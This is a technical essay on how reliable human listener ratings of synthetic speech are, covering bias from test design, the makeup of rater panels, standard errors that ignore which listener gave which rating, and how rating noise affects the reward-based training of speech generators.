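*MOS-Bench* (Huang, Cooper and Toda, 2024) collects eight public datasets for training speech-quality predictors and 17 for testing them. Several contain clips with only one rating. Clips average 1.1 ratings in HablaMOS, a set of synthetic Spanish speech, and 1.3 in the training part of TMHINT-QI, a set of noisy and cleaned-up Mandarin recordings. The largest training set, PSTN, contains almost 59,000 telephone recordings with one to ten ratings each.

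Huang and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of each clip's ratings. The variance is 0 if all listeners give the same score and 4 if half give a 1 and half give a 5. The table shows the average variance for some of the synthetic speech, including test data from the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict listeners' ratings.

| Dataset | Ratings per clip | Average variance between listeners |
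|---|---:|---:|
| BVCC (English, 187 systems) | 8 | 0.63 |
| VoiceMOS 2022, Mandarin speech | 14.2 | 0.78 |
| VoiceMOS 2023, French speech, main task | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| VoiceMOS 2023, converted singing | 6.3 | 0.77 |
| SOMOS (English, 200 systems) | 10.7 | 1.28 |

*The BVCC and SOMOS figures are for their training sets.*

The variance between listeners' ratings is misleading when clips have few ratings. Huang and colleagues note that they counted a clip with one rating as having zero variance, even though a second listener might have disagreed. The average variance was 0.16 in the TMHINT-QI training set and 0.64 in its test set, where every clip has at least three ratings. Both sets contain the same kind of recordings, so the lower training figure mostly reflects missing ratings.

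These variances alone cannot be converted to reliabilities, because they measure listeners' errors and not how much the clips differ in quality. SOMOS probably has low reliability for both reasons. Its synthetic clips all imitate one woman's voice and use the same program to produce the final sound, so the systems differ mainly in rhythm and intonation. Listeners also disagreed about these clips more than about any other collection in *MOS-Bench*. Predictors trained on SOMOS ranked clips worst across the 17 test sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.60 for those trained on BVCC. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of quality in SOMOS. Disagreement among listeners may also have contributed, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

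Disagreement also varied from clip to clip. In BVCC, the variance of a clip's ratings averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.36. In SOMOS, the standard deviation was 0.53. Huang and colleagues infer that listeners agree on many clips and are sharply divided on others, but with so few ratings per clip, some panels will appear to agree and others to disagree by chance. If errors follow a bell curve and every BVCC clip is equally divisive, eight ratings per clip would still produce a standard deviation of about 0.34, close to the observed 0.36.

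Larger panels give clearer evidence of how much disagreement varies between clips. One test set of distorted English speech had about 28 ratings per clip. The variance of each clip's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.23 across clips, twice what chance would produce, so listeners disagreed more about some clips than others. A single rating is less reliable for those clips, but a reward based on one rating gives them the same weight as any other.

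### Taste and noise

Huang and colleagues suggest that if enough people rated each clip, high variance may simply mean that the dataset is challenging and listeners "reasonably disagree". They argue against discarding such datasets when so few exist. Huo and colleagues take a similar view of their split panels. Two attentive listeners may hear the same differences between two clips but disagree about which matters most, for instance a foreign accent or flat emotion.

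Both explanations are plausible, but a split vote can also occur because one listener was distracted. Separating real disagreement from distraction would require repeated ratings from the same people, like those Lavan and Sutherland collected for human voices. The agreement figures given here for synthetic speech compare different listeners.

Ratings of the dialogues from Shen and colleagues have a reliability of 0.25, which leaves 75% of the variance to offsets, taste and noise. Without repeat ratings from the same people, we can't tell how much of that 75% is noise. If the raters scored the same dialogues again a month later, and each person's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.35, offsets and taste would account for 10% of the variance and noise for 65%. If the correlation were 0.85, offsets and taste would account for 60% and noise for 15%.

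In the first case, the average of ten ratings from one person would have a reliability of 0.60. In the second, it would be only 0.29, because repeated ratings from the same person reduce only noise. The developer would then need more listeners and would have to decide whose taste the system should serve. The published correlation of 0.533 between groups fits both cases equally well.

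## What shifts a rating in controlled experiments

Controlled experiments keep the clips fixed, change one condition of the test and measure how much the scores change. They can help explain why listeners differ, while agreement figures only measure how much. Some changes raise or lower every score together, which does no harm when training only compares clips from the same test, but others change which clips score higher.

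### The range of quality in the test

Range-equalising bias is listeners' tendency to spread their ratings over the whole scale even when every clip is good. Cooper and Yamagishi measured it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with the 187 systems in BVCC, which 304 people had rated in a single test. They then ran four tests with 200 new listeners, keeping the better-rated half of the systems each time. Each test reused 32 of the original clips from every remaining system.

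| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in one system's score | Pairs told apart among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original order of the top 11 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 187 (original) | 304 | | 2 of 55 | |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

*Two systems count as told apart if their scores differ by a statistically significant amount.*

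In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. One system's average score fell by 1.28 points, while the largest rise in any of the new tests was 0.15. Chance error in the original score can't explain that fall, because the score averaged 304 ratings and its standard error would have been only about 0.11 even if the ratings had been as scattered as a five-point scale allows. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high scores more often than low ones.

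The narrower tests also separated more pairs of top systems. Extra ratings don't explain this, because the 93-system test separated 11 pairs with 128 ratings per system, while the original test separated only two pairs with 304. But the listeners changed as well as the range. In the smallest test, each system's 384 ratings came from 24 people. Some of the 25 differences may reflect those people's tastes, which a significance test doesn't account for if it treats all the ratings as independent.

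The top 11 systems changed order considerably, but only where the original test had found no clear difference between them. Training on the original scores would therefore have rewarded differences that listeners had not reliably heard.

Adding better systems to a listening test lowers the ratings of the older ones. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a test that included three systems from a 2013 competition and four modern ones. The old systems each lost about a point and kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known TTS model, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Scores from separate tests aren't directly comparable, but stronger competitors may explain part of the fall.

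### Fixed points of comparison

Researchers can reduce this bias by giving every listener the same examples of good and bad speech. In a MUSHRA test, a listener hears several versions of one recording side by side and scores each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original (the reference) and a deliberately poor version (the anchor). In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) instead had listeners rate one system at a time, always with the same reference and anchor. They tested codecs, programs that compress speech, on 100 recordings and collected at least six responses for each.

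For four codecs of medium to high quality, average scores in the one-at-a-time variant were within 0.53 points of the standard MUSHRA scores. When Lechler and Balić tested another set of good codecs and replaced the anchor with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, and two codecs swapped ranks in the one-at-a-time test but not in the standard one. A second round of ratings with the poorer anchor confirmed the original order, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the swap, but they could not fully explain it.

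Anchors make scores comparable across tests only if the tests use the same anchors, and perhaps not even then. Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier MUSHRA experiments in which scores depended on the share of good and bad clips even though the anchors did not change. Speech synthesis adds another difficulty because a TTS system, unlike a codec, doesn't have to reproduce an original and can read a sentence well in many ways. A listener who scores closeness to the reference may mark down a good reading because its intonation differs.

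A simpler precaution is to have listeners rate clips in batches of mixed quality. In *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), listeners heard clips in groups of five that ranged from poor to good, and could compare them before rating. Most clips received only one rating, so averaging across listeners could rarely offset the effect of an unusually strong or weak group.

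### What listeners are asked

A naturalness score combines several qualities, including clear sound, fluent delivery and suitable intonation. The wording of the question can change how much each one counts. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) tested this with 200 clips, 50 from each of three TTS systems and 50 human recordings. Four separate groups of nine Americans each rated all 200 clips under different instructions.

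| Instruction | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate naturalness, with one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Rate naturalness, with longer labels | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Rate naturalness, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

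*Higher scores are better, so a high distortion score means little distortion.*

VITS went from first place to last, but it came last by only 0.01, so the change in its score is more informative than the change in its rank. Its score varied by 1.03 points across the four instructions, while the scores of the other two systems varied by no more than 0.15. VITS apparently had a large advantage in clean sound that disappeared when listeners also considered delivery. Training a generator on the distortion scores would teach it to imitate VITS, but training it on the scores in the last row would not.

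Every listener rated all the systems, so differences in strictness between groups can't explain the changes in ranking. Listeners' tastes might explain some of them, since each row depends on nine people's ratings. The group with one-word labels said afterwards that they had considered fluency, pronunciation, robotic sound and noise. That is close to the list in the last instruction, yet their score for VITS differed by 0.45 from that of the group given that instruction.

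In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) ran several tests on the same clips, varying the size of the scale's steps and what they asked listeners to rate. Each change affected the scores of some systems.

A larger experiment found big shifts in scores but little change in ranking. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, collected ratings from 320 people, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. The 480 clips came from recordings of American and Japanese people speaking English. The researchers removed noise from each recording, kept one copy as it was, and passed three more through different programs that rebuild speech.

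Asked how natural the cleaned recordings sounded, English listeners gave the Americans 4.28 and the Japanese speakers 2.75, although all the speakers were real people. Asking how human-like the speech sounded instead reduced the gap from 1.53 points to 1.06. Among Japanese listeners, the gap fell from 0.90 to 0.35. The order of the four versions stayed largely the same under every wording of the question.

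But the wording did affect how clearly listeners separated the versions. When Japanese listeners rated the Japanese speakers for human-likeness, the best and worst versions differed by 0.59 points. When they rated how natural the same clips sounded "as native speech", the gap was only 0.10. The accent probably lowered every score so much that little room remained for differences in sound quality. A developer training a generator to produce cleaner speech would get a much weaker signal from the second question with the same number of ratings.

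Onda and colleagues found a similar penalty for accents in UTMOS, a widely used program that predicts naturalness scores. It tended to give lower scores to real Japanese speakers whose English was less proficient. Some developers use UTMOS as a reward, which could train a speech generator to weaken accents its users want.

### Who listens

Chiang and colleagues also kept the instructions fixed and changed where they recruited listeners. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, American workers gave the three TTS systems scores from 3.73 to 3.79 and the human recordings 3.87. On Prolific, another recruitment platform, Americans gave the systems 2.81 to 3.12 and the human recordings 4.12. The gap between VITS and human speech was 0.08 on Mechanical Turk and 1.00 on Prolific, even though the clips were the same and both groups of listeners were American.

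Many of the Mechanical Turk workers probably weren't listening carefully. The researchers played 90 of them ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic recording, and asked which sounded more natural. Only 29 workers chose the human recording at least eight times. If all 90 had been guessing, about five would have done so. The table compares scores from the 29 with scores from workers who had good records on the platform but had not taken the test.

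| Workers | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good record on the platform | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Passed the listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

FastSpeech2 and Tacotron 2 swapped places in the ranking, and the differences among the three systems became significant. Recruiting more workers in the original way would have made the scores more precise, but they would still have been nearly equal.

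Workers' locations also affected the scores. British workers were harsher than Americans, particularly towards synthetic speech. They rated FastSpeech2 at 2.64, compared with 3.73 from Americans, but scored the human recordings only 0.16 lower. The order of the systems hardly changed. VITS came first in Britain, India and the United States, and Tacotron 2 was second or tied for second. Chiang and colleagues suggest that differences in accent, tolerance or headphones might be responsible.

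A shared accent can also affect ratings. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners rated speech as more natural when the speaker shared their accent, but the difference was not significant for human speech alone. It appeared once the researchers included synthetic clips. They suspect that most of the models were trained mainly on American speech and so matched Americans' expectations better.

In *MOS-Bias* (2026), men gave ratings about 0.1 higher than women did for both male and female voices. Men averaged 2.93 for male voices and 3.07 for female voices, while women averaged 2.82 and 2.96. The gap between men and women acts like a listener offset, so it cancels if the same panel rates every clip. Both groups also rated female voices 0.14 higher than male voices. If that reflects a preference rather than better clips, changing the balance of men and women on the panel would not remove it, and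 a generator could earn a higher reward by producing more female voices.

### Age and hearing

Most listening tests recruit young people with normal hearing, or don't control for age or hearing. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (Torcoli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 listeners aged 20 to 30 with 67 aged 60 to 95. The clips were dialogue, mostly from films and television, separated from background sound by four versions of speech enhancement. Each person rated 90 clips, some with simulated hearing-aid processing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

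The younger listeners' average scores clearly separated all four versions, with gaps of 4.4 to 21.9 points. The researchers divided the older listeners into four groups by degree of hearing loss. In every group, even the one with normal hearing, the 21.9-point gap fell to 8.4 points or less and the 4.4-point gap was not significant. Older listeners with normal hearing rated clean speech about as highly as the younger listeners did but penalised flaws less.

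Hearing loss had a separate effect. Older people with increasing degrees of loss gave average scores 10.1, 17.9 and 18.4 points lower than older people with normal hearing, equivalent to about 0.4 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. This shift is an offset, so it cancels when the same people rate all the clips, but the smaller gaps between systems don't cancel, because they mean older listeners have weaker preferences.

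Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the smaller gaps, because they hardly changed between the first and second halves of the test. Age doesn't reliably predict how an individual will rate, since seventeen of the older listeners, including some from every hearing group, spread their ratings much as the younger ones did. The older listeners were less familiar with English, the language of most of the clips, but within the older group, familiarity was unrelated to how widely people spread their ratings. The experiment used cleaned-up recordings, so the effect may be larger or smaller for synthetic speech.

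These results complicate the screening that worked so well on Mechanical Turk, because a person who scores good and bad clips alike may be inattentive or may hear little difference between them. Torcoli and colleagues warn that removing such people could bias a panel of mixed ages. Averaging everyone's scores can also misrepresent both younger and older listeners. If young listeners put two systems 22 points apart and older ones put them 8 apart, an evenly mixed panel would show an average gap of 15.

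### Raters who change during a test

Even with a fixed panel, ratings can drift during a session. Listeners may become stricter after hearing many flaws, or less attentive over time. *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) identifies this drift and the choice of raters for each test as important sources of variation that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. The study found that giving each person fewer clips made results more reproducible at no extra cost.

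The example from the statistics section helps to explain why. There, listener offsets had a variance of 0.16, and taste and noise together had 0.48. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 ratings of one system. If n people each rate m clips, the variance that listeners add to the system's score is

0.16 / n + 0.48 / (n × m).

With 1,000 ratings in total, the standard error is 0.13 if ten people rate 100 clips each and 0.05 if 100 people rate ten each. A calculation that ignored who gave which rating would give about 0.03 in both cases. Shorter sessions also leave less time for ratings to drift.

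Shuffling the clips separately for each listener makes drift act more like random noise, because no clip always comes late. This doesn't work when developers collect ratings throughout training, because listeners then hear the clips in the order they were produced. The later clips come from a more advanced generator, so if the panel grows steadily stricter, the generator's progress looks smaller than it is.

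### What more raters can cure

Sorting these causes shows where a larger budget for ratings would help.

| Cause | Effect of adding raters | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary lapses, unusually strict or generous individuals | Errors average out | Fewer clips per person |
| Drift over a session | Little, if everyone hears the clips in the same order | Separate shuffling, shorter sessions |
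| Range of quality in the test | None | The same mix of clips in every test, or direct comparisons |
| Wording and scale | None | One fixed question, or a separate score for each quality |
| People who answer without listening | None, if recruitment stays the same | Attention checks |
| Accent, age and hearing | Each group's opinion becomes clearer, but the groups still differ | Choosing raters who resemble the intended users, or keeping groups separate |

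The effects in the range and wording rows are the most troublesome for single ratings. They affect all the listeners in a test in the same way, so listeners can agree and still give scores that would change in a different test.

### Reusing old ratings

A shifting rating scale is harder to manage during training because the generator keeps improving. Suppose a developer collects ratings in two rounds, and the average clip quality rises from 3 to 4 on the first round's scale. Listeners in the second round hear only the better clips and partly adjust to them, scoring each one half a point lower than the first panel would have.

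A first-round clip of quality 3.6 then gets a rating of 3.6, and a second-round clip of quality 4.0 gets 3.5. The order within each round is correct, but a reward model trained on both rounds together learns that the older clip is better. The average rating rises from 3.0 to 3.5, which is only half of the generator's actual improvement. If listeners adjusted by a whole point, both rounds would have the same average rating, and the reward model would learn to give no reward for whatever had improved.

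Using only the first round of ratings avoids the conflict but gives the reward model little information about good speech. Listeners who hear a wide range of quality may give most good clips similar scores, as they did in the original BVCC test, so their ratings may not capture the differences needed to train an improved generator.

Camp and colleagues found almost no overall change in scores within a year when the test setup stayed the same, so the passage of time alone is less of a concern. But developers who combine published datasets often can't check whether the setups match. Chiang and colleagues examined 80 speech synthesis papers from a 2022 conference and found that 51 did not include the instructions given to listeners and 62 did not name the recruitment platform.

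One remedy is to include some old clips in each new round. If they score half a point lower than before, the developer can add half a point to all the new ratings. The old clips need to cover the whole range of quality, because the shift may not be uniform. In Cooper and Yamagishi's tests, one system lost 1.28 points while some of the best gained slightly, so a single correction would be wrong for both. Old clips also widen the range of quality again, which can hide small differences among the new ones. Asking listeners whether an old or a new clip is better avoids converting between scales, though the answer still depends on the wording of the question and the listener.

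## How stable scores are when a test is repeated

Repeating a listening test with the same clips and instructions but new ratings shows how much of a score is due to chance. Camp and colleagues did this on a large scale at Google. Their tests collected only one rating per clip, so they are the closest measured parallel to a reward based on a single rating.

### Google's repeated tests

The researchers picked 40 cases from a year of the company's crowdsourced tests. In each case, listeners had compared two systems directly and had also rated each system in a separate MOS test of the same material. Some MOS tests were used in more than one case, so the 40 cases covered 113 tests. To avoid favouring either method, the researchers chose ten cases where both methods had found a significant difference, ten where neither had, ten where only the direct comparison had, and ten where only the MOS tests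 had.

Each test collected one rating for each of about 1,000 clips or pairs of clips. Listeners who compared pairs rated them on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3. In October and November 2022, the researchers ran every test again and correlated the two sets of results.

| Result | Correlation between runs | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| MOS of one system | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| Direct comparison of two systems | 0.975 | 0.809 |
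| Difference between two systems' separate MOS | 0.835 | 0.596 |
| The same, with the second system picked at random | 0.945 | 0.893 |

A system's MOS moved by an average of 0.068 points between runs, so a system that scored 4.0 would usually score between 3.9 and 4.1 the second time. Differences between systems were less stable because they include the errors in both scores. With errors of this size, a test would rank two systems in the wrong order about 12% of the time if the real gap were 0.1, but almost never if it were 0.3. Most of the systems Google chose to compare were close in quality. When the researchers paired systems at random, the gaps were larger and the correlation rose to 0.945.

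The correlation of 0.956 also depends on how widely the systems' true scores varied. If those scores had been half as far apart, the same errors would have given a correlation of about 0.84.

Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, found a similar pattern for software that removes background noise. They ran one crowdsourced test on five separate days, with new raters each day. The average correlation between runs was 0.994, although all the scores in a run tended to shift up or down together. Subtracting the score of the untreated recordings removed most of that shift. The best program's advantage over the untreated recordings then ranged from 0.42 to 0.52. Two programs of nearly equal quality were each ahead in two runs and tied in the fifth.

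### Why the usual margins of error were too small

Researchers normally describe the uncertainty of a MOS by its standard error, the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. If two runs each have a standard error s, their scores should differ by about 1.13 × s on average. Camp and colleagues used this relation to check several ways of calculating standard errors against the changes they observed.

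| | MOS | Direct comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed average change between runs | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Change predicted by ordinary standard errors | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Change predicted by resampling listeners | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Change predicted from the effective sample size | 0.068 | 0.046 |

They estimate that the ordinary method understates the standard error by a factor of 2.83 for MOS and 1.67 for comparisons, though the rounded figures in the table give about 1.7 for comparisons. For a typical MOS test, a researcher would have reported a 95% margin of ±0.04 when the real one was about ±0.12. Two systems 0.1 apart would have looked clearly different, even though a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The ordinary standard error should, if anything, have been a little too large, because it allows for chance in the choice of clips and both runs used the same clips.

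The ordinary formula assumes that the ratings are independent. But a strict listener who rates 50 clips lowers all 50 scores, and the formula counts these as 50 separate pieces of evidence that the system is poor.

Resampling by listener, or cluster bootstrapping, avoids this mistake. Suppose four people rate 25 clips each. Two strict listeners average 3.5, two generous ones average 4.5, and each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6. A computer draws four listeners at random, allowing repeats, and averages all their ratings, thousands of times over. About one draw in 16 contains only strict listeners and averages 3.5, and about one in 16 contains only generous listeners and averages 4.5. The standard deviation of these averages, 0.25, is the estimated standard error. The ordinary formula would give 0.08 because it treats the 100 ratings as if they were drawn one by one, which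 would nearly always balance strict and generous ratings.

### Effective sample size

A formula gives a similar correction without resampling. Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings by the same listener, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between listeners. If each rating has variance v, the sum of one listener's m ratings has variance

m × v + m × (m − 1) × ρ × v.

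The first part is what independent ratings would give. The second comes from the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of ratings that share a listener. Together they are 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent ratings, a ratio that statisticians call the design effect. For n ratings in equal groups of m, the effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Squaring Google's factor of 2.83 for MOS gives a design effect of about 8, so a mean of 1,000 ratings was about as precise as a mean of 125 independent ones. If each listener had rated 50 clips, a ρ of about 0.14 would produce this effect. The table applies this ρ to 1,000 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.66, which is roughly what the ordinary standard errors imply for Google's MOS tests.

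| Listeners | Clips per listener | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 442 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 50 | 127 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 67 | 0.08 |

Giving the same 20 people more clips would hardly help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 20 / 0.14, or about 143. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would equal the number of listeners. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) describe this limit for patients who share a medical practice in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. Even a tiny ρ matters in large groups. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a ρ of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per group makes the true standard error more than three times the ordinary one.

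Listeners rarely rate equal numbers of clips. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average group size for m when sizes are similar, or the largest group size for a cautious estimate.

Camp and colleagues also tested whether resampling listeners gave larger standard errors only because it draws ratings in large blocks. They kept the blocks the same size but filled them with ratings from random listeners. The standard errors fell almost to their ordinary values, so the increase came from the listeners themselves rather than the size of the blocks.

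The corrected standard errors were accurate on average but only a rough guide to any one test. For MOS, their rank correlation with the actual changes between runs was 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for ordinary standard errors. For comparisons, the correction did not clearly improve predictions of which tests would change most.

Analyses of language model tests also make the mistake of treating related answers as independent. Several questions may concern one passage, so a model that misinterprets it can get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring this grouping made the standard error on one reading test about three times too small. An early listening protocol described in *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis, also pooled all trials as if they were independent. For any future test, the paper recommends either a statistical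 model that accounts for listeners and sentences or resampling in groups.

### Ratings against direct comparisons

Google's results suggest that direct comparisons are more reliable than MOS tests for deciding which of two systems is better. A comparison test with about 1,000 judgements reproduced its result better than two MOS tests with about 2,000 ratings in total, although each judgement required listening to two clips. MOS tests with fewer listeners also changed significantly more between runs, but Camp and colleagues found no such relation for comparisons. They suggest using comparisons when a developer cannot recruit many listeners.

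The advantage is less certain for ranking. The rank correlation was 0.81 ± 0.11 for comparisons and 0.60 ± 0.21 for differences in MOS, so the ranges overlap. The MOS tests were also at a disadvantage because each contained only one system, so listener offsets did not cancel when different people rated systems A and B. The researchers leave MOS tests with several systems to future work.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) ran new listening tests on clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, an annual speech synthesis competition. They compared MOS ratings, pairwise choices and a method in which listeners pick the best and worst of several clips, and judged all three "broadly equally valid". In the review *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*,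 Cooper (2025) concludes that MOS tests have become saturated and that pairwise tests separate systems better. Both can be right, because the 2013 systems differed greatly in quality and modern ones often do not.

The main argument against comparisons is that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, from 55 pairs for 11 systems to 15,225 for 175. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, so that listeners spend less time on pairs whose result is already clear.

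### How many ratings a system score needs

Yasuda and Toda calculated how many ratings a MOS needs for a given 95% margin of error. They used a toy case in which each rating is yes or no and 80% are yes. On the five-point scale, this means 80% of ratings are 5 and 20% are 1, for a mean of 4.2.

| Margin of error on the five-point scale | Ratings needed |
|---:|---:|
| ±0.3 | 120 |
| ±0.1 | 1,000 |
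| ±0.05 | 3,920 |
| ±0.01 | 100,081 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so ten times the precision requires about a hundred times as many ratings. A developer who wants to confirm an improvement of 0.02 points probably can't afford the test.

The yes-or-no assumption makes these figures pessimistic, because it gives ratings with a mean of 4.2 the largest possible standard deviation, 1.6 points. With a standard deviation of 0.66, as in Google's tests, about 170 independent ratings would give a margin of ±0.1. But the toy case also assumes that ratings are independent, which makes the figures optimistic. Multiplying 170 by Google's design effect of 8 gives about 1,300, so 1,000 ratings is still close to the right number for tests of that kind.

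Yasuda and Toda point out that the usual bell-curve formula also makes scores look more reliable than they are, because it slightly understates the chance of large errors. For a margin of ±0.1, it puts the number of ratings needed at 983 instead of 1,000. This error is much smaller than the one caused by ignoring which listener gave which rating.

They then examined 175 systems from the VoiceMOS Challenge, with an average of 227 ratings each. Every method gave margins that overlapped heavily between systems with similar scores, especially in the middle of the scale. Two scores can differ significantly even when their margins overlap. With margins of ±0.1, a difference of about 0.14 is significant, but the intervals overlap until the scores are 0.2 apart. However, when 175 systems share a scale four points wide, neighbouring systems can be at most 0.023 apart on average, so no affordable test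 could put all of them in a reliable order.

In Cooper and Yamagishi's *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), each person heard only one clip from each system. Every rating of a system therefore came from a different listener, which makes dependence between a listener's ratings less of a problem in these data.

### How many listeners

Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, surveyed papers from a 2014 speech conference and found that more than 60% based their conclusions on fewer than 20 listeners. To find out how many are enough, they reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which 194 people had rated ten synthesis systems and natural speech. They drew random groups of listeners of increasing size and compared each group's ranking with the ranking from all the listeners.

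With 30 paid listeners in soundproof booths, the rank correlation with the full ranking passed 0.98. Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each MOS, or five clips of each system per person. They warn that these correlations may be too high, especially for large groups, because the full ranking includes the same ratings. Ratings from online volunteers were noisier, and the researchers advise collecting significantly more data from crowdsourced panels.

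A test should have a minimum number of listeners as well as a minimum number of ratings, because the effective sample size depends on both. With ρ at 0.14, 150 ratings from 30 people are equivalent to 96 independent ratings, but 150 ratings from three people are equivalent to only 19.

Crowdsourced tests of telephone speech follow P.808, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union. Its advice on how many votes to collect is based on research by Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020) in *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*. They collected new online ratings for three sets of recordings that laboratories had already tested, then drew samples of 10 to 200 votes for each type of distortion. The table shows the rank correlation between the online and laboratory scores, calculated from the curves they fitted.

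| Recordings | 10 votes | 60 votes | 200 votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| British English | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Swiss German | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| American English | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Agreement hardly improves after about 60 votes, the minimum that Naderi and colleagues recommend. With that many votes, the 95% interval was still nearly 0.4 points wide. More votes would narrow it further but would not bring the Swiss German scores much closer to the laboratory's. The laboratory's listeners were in Switzerland, while about nine in ten online workers were from Germany, which the researchers suspect explains part of the gap.

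### Stable systems and uncertain clips

All these recommendations concern the average score of a system or a type of distortion. In the British recordings, each type of distortion covered 24 clips, so 60 votes for one type would average 2.5 per clip.

When the budget is fixed, collecting one rating per clip can be the best way to compare systems, because it covers more material. For machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports the opposite for some comparisons of AI models, where as many as 100 responses per item made the results more reproducible. The performance measure may matter, because errors in individual items can cancel out in a plain average,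 but a measure that compares a model's answer with the majority view of each item needs that majority to be reliable.

Cooper and Yamagishi had new listeners rate clips from past competitions and correlated the new scores with the original ones. Across the competitions, the correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for systems but from 0.55 to 0.87 for individual clips, even though each new clip score averaged eight ratings. In the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, the correlation was 0.96 for systems and only 0.55 for clips. Some of the disagreement comes from changes to the test, since the mix of systems was different and the new listeners were all native speakers of Japanese. But those changes also affected the system scores, and the systems still ranked in much the same order.

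Differences between systems also raise the clip correlations, so among clips from one system the correlation would probably be lower.

Camp and colleagues did not report how much the ratings of individual clips changed between runs. This can be estimated by assuming that a quarter of the variance in Google's ratings came from real differences between clips, the share calculated earlier for the dialogues from Shen and colleagues. A clip's two ratings would then differ by an average of about 0.65 points, nearly ten times the observed change in a system's MOS. Two clips from the same system would rank in the same order in both runs only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raising the reliability of each clip's score to 0.80 would take 12 ratings per clip, or about 12,000 in total, whereas 1,000 ratings were already enough to keep the system's average stable to within about a tenth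 of a point.

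## How rating errors reach the trained model

Training a generator combines small adjustments from thousands of clips, so no single clip needs an accurate score. Independent rating errors tend to cancel if the algorithm only adds up ratings, but they can distort what the generator learns if the algorithm picks the highest-rated clip, converts ratings into preferences or rescales them.

### Errors in a policy gradient

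GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. For each clip, the algorithm finds the change in the generator's parameters that would make the clip more likely. It multiplies that change by the clip's reward minus a baseline, such as the group's average, and then averages over all n clips:

update = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − b) × gᵢ.

The update is the average of (rᵢ − b) × gᵢ over a batch of clips, where rᵢ is the reward for clip i, b is the baseline and gᵢ is the direction that makes clip i more likely. If each reward is the clip's quality plus an error eᵢ, the update gains an extra term, the average of eᵢ × gᵢ. When the errors average zero for every clip, so does this term. The update is then the same on average as with perfect ratings, but it varies more from batch to batch.

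For example, suppose one parameter controls how often a generator reads a sentence in style A rather than style B. The generator currently uses each style half the time, and their true average ratings are 3.9 and 3.6. With a baseline of 3.75 and perfect ratings, every clip pushes the parameter towards A by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, where 0.5 is the size of gᵢ for two equally likely options. If one listener rates each clip, with an error standard deviation of 0.8, the pushes still average 0.075 but have a standard deviation of 0.4. A single push is then towards A only 57% of the time, but the average of 100 pushes is towards A 97% of the time.

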